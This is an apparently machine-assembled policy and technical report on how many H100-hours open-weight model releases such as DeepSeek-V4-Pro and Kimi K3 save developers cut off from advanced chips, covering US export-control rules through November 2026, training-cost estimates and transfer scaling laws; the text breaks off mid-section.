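# How much compute released AI models save developers who are cut off from leading chips

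## Released models, chip controls and the meaning of saved compute

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Export controls are rules on what companies may sell abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most capable AI chips out of China, and later out of Russia and other countries. A constrained actor is a lab, firm or state program that these controls keep from buying or renting leading AI chips freely. Training a strong model from scratch takes thousands of such chips for weeks or months, but downloading one takes only an internet connection and disk space, so a constrained actor can obtain a released model that it would have struggled to train itself. The chip time this saves depends on how much compute the model took to train, what other models were free to download,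 and which chips the actor can still get.

### What a developer releases

A language model is a program that turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. The output is meaningless until the model is trained, which means repeatedly running data through the program, scoring the output and adjusting the weights to improve the score. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the US Commerce Department office that runs the chip controls. Its 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explains that the weights are the valuable part of a model because developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, and outsiders can reverse engineer much of the rest, but producing a new set of weights may be far harder.

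Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of language, fact and code but may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text in bulk, for instance to improve its Russian or its chemistry, and either the model's maker or another developer can do it. A released base is any trained model whose weights anyone can download and train further, including one that its maker has already post-trained. A developer who starts from a released base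 skips pretraining and needs compute only for the training they add.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, because everyone who downloaded it has a copy. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* notes that neither the company nor a government can take such a model back, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same fact. By contrast, a developer can cut off access to a model that stays on its own servers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the US developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off access for its customers. The government lifted the order on June 30, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. People who hold a model's weights can also remove its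 safeguards by training it not to refuse requests, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes.

### Counting compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 of them per second at its peak. No training run keeps its chips at the peak, because they wait for data, for memory and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and the figure means little without the chip's name. The conversion is a single division:

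H100-hours = training FLOP ÷ (10^15 × utilisation × 3,600)

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million, which would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than nine months.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. On the performance figures in the National Law Review (2026), one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Because the conversion compares only peak speed, a chip with slow memory, weak links to other chips or immature software may match an H100's peak but fall well short of it in a long training run. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore best read as an upper limit on the chips' real training capacity.

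### Gross and net saving

The gross saving from a released base model is the compute a developer would need to reproduce it from scratch. Suppose that is 2.4 million H100-hours. A constrained lab with 1,000 H100s could do the work in 2,400 hours, or 100 days, if it reached the same utilisation and used the chips for nothing else.

Now suppose a slightly weaker model has been free to download for some months, and 120,000 H100-hours of continued pretraining would bring it level with the new one. The lab could have done that training in five days. The net saving is the compute an actor would need to match the released base model starting from the best other model available to it. Here that is 120,000 H100-hours, a twentieth of the gross saving.

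The gross saving depends only on the released model, while the net saving depends on how much better that model is than the next best one available to the lab. If the lab has no comparable model, the two savings are equal. If it already has access to an equally good one, the net saving is zero, however much compute the new model took to train. The gross saving can therefore be ten or more times the net saving when several developers publish models of similar strength, which is roughly the present situation. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* records two strong Chinese releases within about a month in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with a promise to publish the weights by July 27.

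Net saving is the better measure of what one more release changes, but it is hard to estimate. It requires judging how much training would close the gap between two models, and some gaps come from better data or methods, which extra chip time does not supply. Net savings also do not add up across releases. If five developers publish near-identical models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release saved a constrained actor almost nothing, because the other four were available. Yet together the five releases saved that actor a whole pretraining run. A developer deciding about a single release should therefore look mainly at the net saving, while a government deciding whether to restrict open weights as a class needs a figure much closer to the gross saving.

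A common test of a release's risk is how much the model would help a person with little skill, such as a novice trying to make a pathogen. A state program or a large Chinese lab is different, because it may have excellent engineers, plenty of data and a generous budget, and lack only chips. Its own staff could already supply most of what it would learn from the model's answers, but the weights are the product of computing power it cannot freely buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security based its case for controlling weights on this point, arguing that hostile states that obtain a model's architecture and code still cannot train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips. *The open weight paradox* is named for the tension that arises when the same government restricts chips but not published weights. The paradox is real but easy to overstate, because a constrained actor still needs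 chips to post-train a downloaded model, run it for many users and experiment with successors.

### The chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The first chip controls, introduced in October 2022, required a license to ship China certain advanced chips, computers containing them, or equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said the aim was to prevent certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing their own advanced AI and weapons modeling.

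In October 2023 the Bureau changed the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. It also began to require licenses for shipments to any country if they were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by taking delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore.

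A developer that couldn't buy leading chips could still rent the use of chips in someone else's data center, which is called remote access. The Bureau had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, which the National Law Review attributes largely to data centers built to serve Chinese customers.

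The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to control the whole chain. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries. Most other countries, except China and others under embargo, received a quota, which by default equalled about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. The rule also required a license for certain model weights for the first time. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the federal code for another year and a half.

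In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened one of its controls on China by reviewing applications to export H200-class chips case by case instead of refusing them almost automatically. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. According to the National Law Review, applicants have to meet nine certification requirements, including a cap tied to US shipments and a promise by cloud companies receiving the chips not to transfer model weights trained on them.

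### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, before the public had commented. It is aimed at the rental market for computing power. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for companies from the restricted countries.

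The Bureau measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 TPP. The threshold therefore falls at 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, by the National Law Review's count. Separate sites count together if they share work as one pool. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s running for a year produce just under 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to train what counted as a serious model a few years ago, and about a tenth of the level at which the 2025 rule began to control weights.

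The restricted countries are Macau and those in Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries besides Macau, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives 22. A company counts as restricted, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

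Data centers that already provide restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests reading it as more than the same 12 million TPP.

As written, the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access. That bill has not become law. The Bureau nonetheless maintains that part of the ban was already in force because the 2023 rule covered chips shipped for a data center whose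 main remote user is a restricted company.

### The legal status of published weights

American rules have treated weights differently from chips. The Diffusion Rule controlled weights only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and the developer had not published them. According to the rule's preamble, a company could also add up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training to a published model, or 25 percent of the training total if that was more, and keep the result outside the control. (Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) gives lower limits, 10^25 FLOP or 10 percent.) Even 10^25 FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours.

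When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained its exemption for open-weight models in January 2025, it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less compute and partly because closed developers kept their better algorithms to themselves. It concluded that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It expected publication to help small groups studying model safety, small firms building products such as translation software, and governments and independent researchers who want to examine a model's dangers for themselves. It promised to keep watching and to reconsider if the risks grew, so a much stronger open model would have reopened the question.

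In the same rule, the Bureau also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them when a better model was free to download. This exemption comes very close to the idea of net saving. The same reasoning applies to a new open release that adds little to the models already available, though the Bureau did not draw that conclusion.

None of this is still in force. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, and with it the control on weights. The government has not introduced a replacement for published models. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the White House told American developers in August 2026 that its new safety-testing framework would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, although some officials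 had considered restricting such models.

A clause in the November rule could still affect released models indirectly. Computing power rented to a customer counts as provided "for" a restricted company if the exporter has reason to know that the customer trains models for such a company, takes part in that training, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this wording from the rule's preamble. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the clause similarly, as do Katten and A&O Shearman.

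A European developer might rent 5,000 H100s in Norway, train a model and publish it. It is unclear whether the developer would then have provided the model to every Chinese company that downloads it, because the quoted clause does not mention publication and the law firms do not settle the point. The clause could be read broadly, since "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and Chinese downloads of a popular open model are close to certain. But a narrower reading seems more natural. Providing a model "to" a company suggests a particular recipient, and Katten presents the clause as a way to identify the real customer behind a contract. The Bureau also said in 2025 that it generally does not require a license for published weights, and it would be odd to reverse that practice silently in the same rule that abolishes the only control on weights.

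Even the broad reading would not restrict the weights themselves. The license requirement applies to the chips, so it would fall on whoever supplied or operated the data center in Norway and would not apply to a developer training inside the United States. The Bureau can still clarify the matter, since it is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article.

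## What a released model cost to train, from training reports and company accounts

American law lets a constrained actor download published weights, so the next question is how much chip time the download replaces. Few developers publish how many chip-hours they used to train a model, but most publish the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on, from which anyone can estimate the chip-hours to within a factor of two or three.

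### From parameters and tokens to chip-hours

The estimate starts with the amount of arithmetic in the run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The active parameters are the weights used to process a given token. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small AI developer, explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, or four more operations.

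The formula leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the tokens before it, so it slightly underestimates the arithmetic in training. Attention's share of that arithmetic grows with the length of the training texts, which developers don't always report. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the share at about 2 percent in pretraining.

Dividing the FLOP by (the chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600), as in the previous section, gives the accelerator-hours for any chip. The difficult input is utilisation, which varies by a factor of two or more between runs and which outsiders usually have to guess.

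### Why only active parameters count

An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight on every token. Most of the large open models of the past two years are instead mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a pool of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that each such layer of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 experts, and that the router scores them all and picks the best 16 for each token. Two shared experts also run on every token. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, but only 104.2 billion are active for any one token, while the rest stay in memory unused. Different tokens go to different experts, so training updates the whole pool even though each token uses only a small part of it.

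Using total parameters instead of active ones greatly overstates training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese release, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. With the total, the formula gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the threshold at which the 2025 Diffusion Rule would have begun to control unpublished weights. With the active count, it gives the correct figure, about a tenth of that threshold.

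Idle experts still take up memory, so developers have to spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it uses. The other chips then wait for the chip with the busiest expert. This waiting lowers utilisation, so a mixture-of-experts model may need more chip-hours than a dense model with the same amount of arithmetic.

### The disclosed hours

Two developers have published both the arithmetic and the hours, which makes it possible to check what utilisation large runs really reach.

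*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million H800-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for training it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them and finished pretraining in under two months. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per H800-hour of pretraining, or 34 percent of the chip's peak.

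The 34 percent utilisation is measured against the chips' peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17 percent. The 34 percent figure is the right one for converting FLOP into hours, as long as the calculation also uses the 16-bit peak speed.

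Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense American model from 2024. Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training took 30.84 million H100-hours. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at 34 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the same as for DeepSeek. The match is partly a coincidence, because Meta had better links between its chips and a simpler model, while DeepSeek gained from using 8-bit arithmetic.

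Other evidence suggests lower utilization. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 percent for steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. The research group Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s. The table below therefore uses 30 percent, which is reasonable for a skilled team and optimistic for most others.

| Model (developer) | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Training FLOP | Accelerator-hours |
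|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million H100-hours, disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.788 million H800-hours, disclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 million H100-hours, calculated |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 32 billion | 15.5 + about 15 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.4 million H100-hours, calculated |
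| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 million H100-hours, calculated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.0 million H100-hours, calculated |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 104 billion | no figure | 6.2 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | 0.58 million H100-hours per trillion tokens, calculated |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 million H100-hours, calculated |
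| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.1 million H100-hours, calculated |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 55 billion | no figure | 3.3 × 10^23 per trillion tokens | 0.31 million H100-hours per trillion tokens, calculated |

The developers' technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), give the sizes and token counts for the Chinese models. Among the American models, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for Trinity, and Magic took Nemotron's token count from Nvidia's report.

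The row for Kimi K2.5 counts two training runs, because Moonshot made the model by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. A developer starting from scratch would have to do both runs. Moonshot already had K2, so it needed only the second, which accounts for about half the total.

Kimi K3 is the strongest model in the table, and its training compute is the hardest to estimate. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters, but neither the launch announcement by Moonshot's product team (Kimi, 2026) nor the Kimi model card gives a token count. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for the original K2, the run took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly as much as V4-Pro. If it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, these estimates correspond to 9 million and 19 million H100-hours.

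Amazon's Ergo has the same gap. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, Jeff Bezos announced it on December 1, 2026, and 55 billion of its parameters are active. Training it on 20 trillion tokens, the number used for Nemotron, would have taken about 6 million H100-hours. Training it on V4-Pro's 33 trillion would have taken about 10 million. These estimates only illustrate scale, since the launch coverage doesn't link Ergo to either token count.

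The table's figures cover only pretraining, except for the two disclosed totals. When a developer releases post-trained weights, as Moonshot did with K2.5 and K3, anyone satisfied with the result also saves the cost of post-training. That stage made up 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's total cost. It was surely a much larger share for the 2026 models, so their figures are too low by an unknown amount.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked through

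DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best case for a full calculation, because it is recent and large and both inputs come from its developer. The arithmetic is:

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate of training compute is well supported, since Magic counted 48.85 billion active weights in the published files and arrived at 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, an H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^15 × 0.30 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, training would take 9.0 million H100-hours, or 37 days on 10,000 H100s.

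Utilisation moves the answer a great deal:

| Utilisation | H100-hours for V4-Pro | Where the percentage comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7 million | a very well tuned run |
| 34% | 7.9 million | implied by the DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 disclosures |
| 30% | 9.0 million | the assumption in the main table |
| 21% | 12.8 million | Beam, steady running |
| 18% | 15.0 million | Beam, with restarts |
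| 15% | 18.0 million | the low end of Epoch AI's range |

DeepSeek's utilisation was probably near the top of this table, given its record with V3. But the compute a download saves depends on the utilisation the downloader would have reached training the model itself. A state program with a new team, mixed hardware and unreliable software might manage 15 percent. At that rate, downloading the model would save it 18 million H100-hours, more than twice the 8 million DeepSeek may have used.

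Training takes fewer chip-hours on newer chips, even at low utilisation. The B300's 16-bit peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so a B300 at 18 percent utilisation does more computation per hour than an H100 at 34 percent. Training V4-Pro on B300s at 18 percent utilisation would take about 6.7 million chip-hours.

The saving looks modest in dollars. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes a rental price of $2 per H800-hour, at which 9 million hours cost $18 million. A national program could easily afford that. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

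### What the same model would cost to make today

The compute used to train an older model is a poor guide to how much its release saves developers today, because matching the model may now take far less. Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest example. Meta used eleven times as many chip-hours to train it as DeepSeek needed for V3 a few months later, and according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, V3 performed as well or better. After V3 appeared, no informed developer would have used 30 million H100-hours to match Llama 3.1.

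DeepSeek's own models show a similar decline. Training V4-Flash took about a quarter less arithmetic than training V3. In DeepSeek's tests, the V4-Flash base model outscored the base model of V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on most benchmarks. The largest gains were in world knowledge and long texts, while V3.2 still scored higher on some code and math tests.

Magic reports a much bigger change. It measured how well models predict text they have not seen, a test that works on base models before any post-training. One of its models, trained with 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, matched V4-Pro's base with roughly a fiftieth of the arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, that is about 150,000 H100-hours instead of 9 million. The reduction varied widely by subject, from 21-fold on math papers to 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on worked solutions to math problems. Magic gave low priority to local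 news, sports and facts about notable people, so its model can't fully replace a general one.

Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives Amazon's estimate that Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2's base model on unseen code.

The gross saving therefore depends on an actor's methods as well as on the model. The 9 million hours for V4-Pro are about right for a lab that can follow DeepSeek's published recipe. A team whose methods are two years old would save more than the table shows. A lab with methods as good as Magic's would save far less by downloading V4-Pro, at least for coding and research. Magic attributes its advance to tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but doesn't spell them out, so a constrained actor can't simply adopt them. The table remains the sensible starting point for actors that rely on public methods.

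### Does a download also spare the experiments?

Before the final training run, which produces the published model, a developer tests designs, data mixtures and settings on smaller models, generates synthetic data, and trains some models it never releases. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU hours for V3 excludes all such research. If downloading a model also saved a developer this work, the saving could be several times larger than the figures in the table.

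In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), who work with Epoch AI, estimated how much of developers' research and development compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs, but that estimate covered one company in one year. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and Z.ai had spent $216 million from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

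To estimate the cost of final training runs, Denain and Wu took the training FLOP of the models each company released over a matching period, shifted one quarter later because spending comes before release. They converted FLOP into chip-hours by the same division and multiplied by a rental price. Neither utilisation nor price was public, so they drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges, mostly 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, to see how much the results varied. Final runs made up an estimated 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax.

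These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That calculation is inconsistent, however, because it removes the video models' final training runs but keeps the research that led to them. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not the company's own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent.

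Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to establish a rule. They expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since those developers can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

Figures from a fourth developer, Magic, offer a rough check. Magic reports that its last three full-scale runs used 3.85, 1.91 and 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP. The most recent, which produced its current best model, accounts for 22 percent of their combined compute. Including small experiments in the total would lower that share.

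These shares mean that total research and development compute is four to ten times the compute used in the final runs. For V4-Pro, that would raise 9 million H100-hours to between 36 and 90 million. The larger number is an upper bound on the compute saved, and probably a loose one.

One reason is that a company's research budget covers not only the models it has just released but also basic research, abandoned projects and early work on the next generation. Someone who downloads V4-Pro skips only the experiments that V4-Pro needed. The larger reason is that a developer reproducing V4-Pro wouldn't repeat most of those experiments, because DeepSeek has published their results. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the number of layers and experts, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the order in which training moved to longer texts. It also describes two remedies for sudden instabilities during training.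 Finding those remedies may have taken DeepSeek a lot of chip time, but anyone can now read about them for free, whether or not they download the weights.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with no more hardware than eight H100s. A lab with limited compute could therefore have found many of the ideas behind a strong model. However, the compute needed for the most compute-intensive innovations doubles every year. The catalogue also covers only methods that worked, so it leaves out the compute that developers used on ideas that failed.

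Denain and Wu measured spending, and they warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending on rented chips follows hours rather than operations, so the ratio of four to ten is a better estimate for chip-hours than for FLOP. The difference hardly matters to a developer with limited access to chips, because a chip waiting between two experiments is just as unavailable as one that is working.

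For a release as well documented as V4-Pro, a multiplier between one and two seems more plausible than one between four and ten. A team following the published recipe would still need trial runs to find its own bugs, and would have to assemble 33 trillion tokens of good text, some of which may take compute to generate or filter. At 30 percent utilisation, a multiplier in that lower range gives a saving of 9 to 18 million H100-hours. The multiplier would be higher if a developer published the weights but kept its methods secret, because the weights would then reflect the results of experiments that outsiders couldn't read about.

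### What the downloader still has to pay for

Any new skill needs new training, and in 2026 that mostly means reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out how to count the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, which takes one forward pass per token, and a frozen reference copy reads them, which takes another. Each forward pass takes two operations per weight per token. The model then learns from the answers, which takes the usual six, so the total is ten instead of six. Utilisation is also lower, because writing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. Outsiders know little about utilisation at this stage, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another.

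Reinforcement learning at 10 percent of a chip's peak speed takes about five times as many chip-hours per token as pretraining at 30 percent. If a state program had V4-Pro generate 100 billion tokens of answers and then trained the model on them, it would need about 136,000 H100-hours, or about 1.5 percent of the 9 million it saved by downloading the model.

Training a narrow skill can take even less compute. Magic trained one of its base models on math problems, with no worked examples beforehand, and the model passed 90 percent on a well-known competition exam after using about 0.2 percent of its pretraining compute. A broad, dependable agent takes much more. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of effort, and then merged their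 abilities into a single model. Across training and testing, Moonshot started 51.2 million small virtual machines for the models to work in. Someone who downloads K3 gets the result of this training, but would need similar infrastructure to take the model much further in a direction of their own.

At this point size becomes an obstacle, and the relevant measure is the total number of parameters. Under a common method, training every weight of a model requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight itself, its pending adjustment and some running averages. For K3 that is about 44 terabytes, the combined memory of 550 H100s. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory but can change the model somewhat less. Full training of K3 is hard even for specialists with unrestricted chips. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe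 how their company, Applied Compute, had to redesign parts of its training system to do it efficiently.

Final training runs account for between a tenth and a quarter of a developer's spending on research and development compute, according to Denain and Wu's figures. A downloaded model can replace a final run, but a lab that wants to build a successor that surpasses it would still have to pay for the experiments that make up most of the budget.

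Finally, developers need enough hardware to run the model. Kimi K3's published weights take up four bits each, so the model fills about 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen H100s could just about hold the weights, but they would have no memory left to run the model. Each conversation also needs memory. According to codepointer, K3 stores at least 27,648 bytes per token, so a conversation that fills its million-token limit adds about 28 gigabytes. The model card says K3 is compatible with a Dell server that uses Nvidia's B300 chips, which have much more memory than H100s. Kimi recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links to serve the model efficiently.

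Other releases ask for less. Mint gives the minimum for the most compressed version of Amazon's Ergo as four of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Almost any state program could obtain 64 chips, and even if they were H100s, that would be less than a tenth of the 758 at which the November 2026 rule takes effect. Running them for a year uses about 560,000 chip-hours, or about 6 percent of what it took to train V4-Pro. Sixty-four chips may be enough for a research group or an intelligence unit, but serving the public requires more chips as the number of users grows. According to genaiassembling, Kimi ran short of compute when K3 came out and had to stop accepting new subscribers.

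## Experiments on how much earlier training is worth to later training

A released base model saves a developer all the compute used to train it only if all of that training helps produce the model the developer wants. This is true for a developer that would be content with the released model itself. But a developer cut off from leading chips may want a larger model, or one that knows more Russian or more chemistry, and then part of the training may be of no use to it. Researchers measure how much of the earlier training helps by training two models toward the same goal, one from a checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier model's weights) and the other from random weights. They then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same test score or the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

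### Effective data transferred

The measure that later work builds on comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. At OpenAI, they took models that had learned from English text and trained them further on the programming language Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model starting from random weights would have needed to match one that had read English first. It followed a simple formula:

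D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python in the further training, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The exponent α describes how fast the transfer grows as the developer adds Python, and Hernandez and colleagues read a small α as a sign that the old and new data are close. The exponent β describes how fast the transfer grows with the size of the model. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38, with data counted in characters. Ten times as much Python therefore multiplies the transfer by 1.5, and ten times as many parameters multiply it by 2.4.

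The base model multiplies a developer's data by a smaller factor when the developer has more of it. For a model with a billion parameters and 10 million characters of Python, the formula gives a transfer of about 900 million characters, or 91 times the developer's data. With 100 million characters of Python, the transfer grows to 1.4 billion characters, which is only 14 times the developer's data.

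The models had learned English from 24 billion characters of text, so a transfer of 1.4 billion characters is about 6 percent of that. When half of the earlier training data was code in other programming languages, the formula gives 3.2 billion characters.

The formula holds only when Python data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as a tenth or less of the amount at which more data practically stops helping. In that range, increasing model size stopped improving models trained from random weights but kept improving those pretrained on English. So if a state program has only a small collection of specialist documents, no amount of compute spent training on those documents alone would replace the pretrained model.

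When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models instead did worse if they had first been trained on English, an effect the researchers called ossification. They had done little to tune the settings for further training, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

### Saturation and the break-even point

Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the base model but not the length of its training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied the length of the earlier training instead. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) varied the lengths of both the earlier and later training in more than 450 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters.

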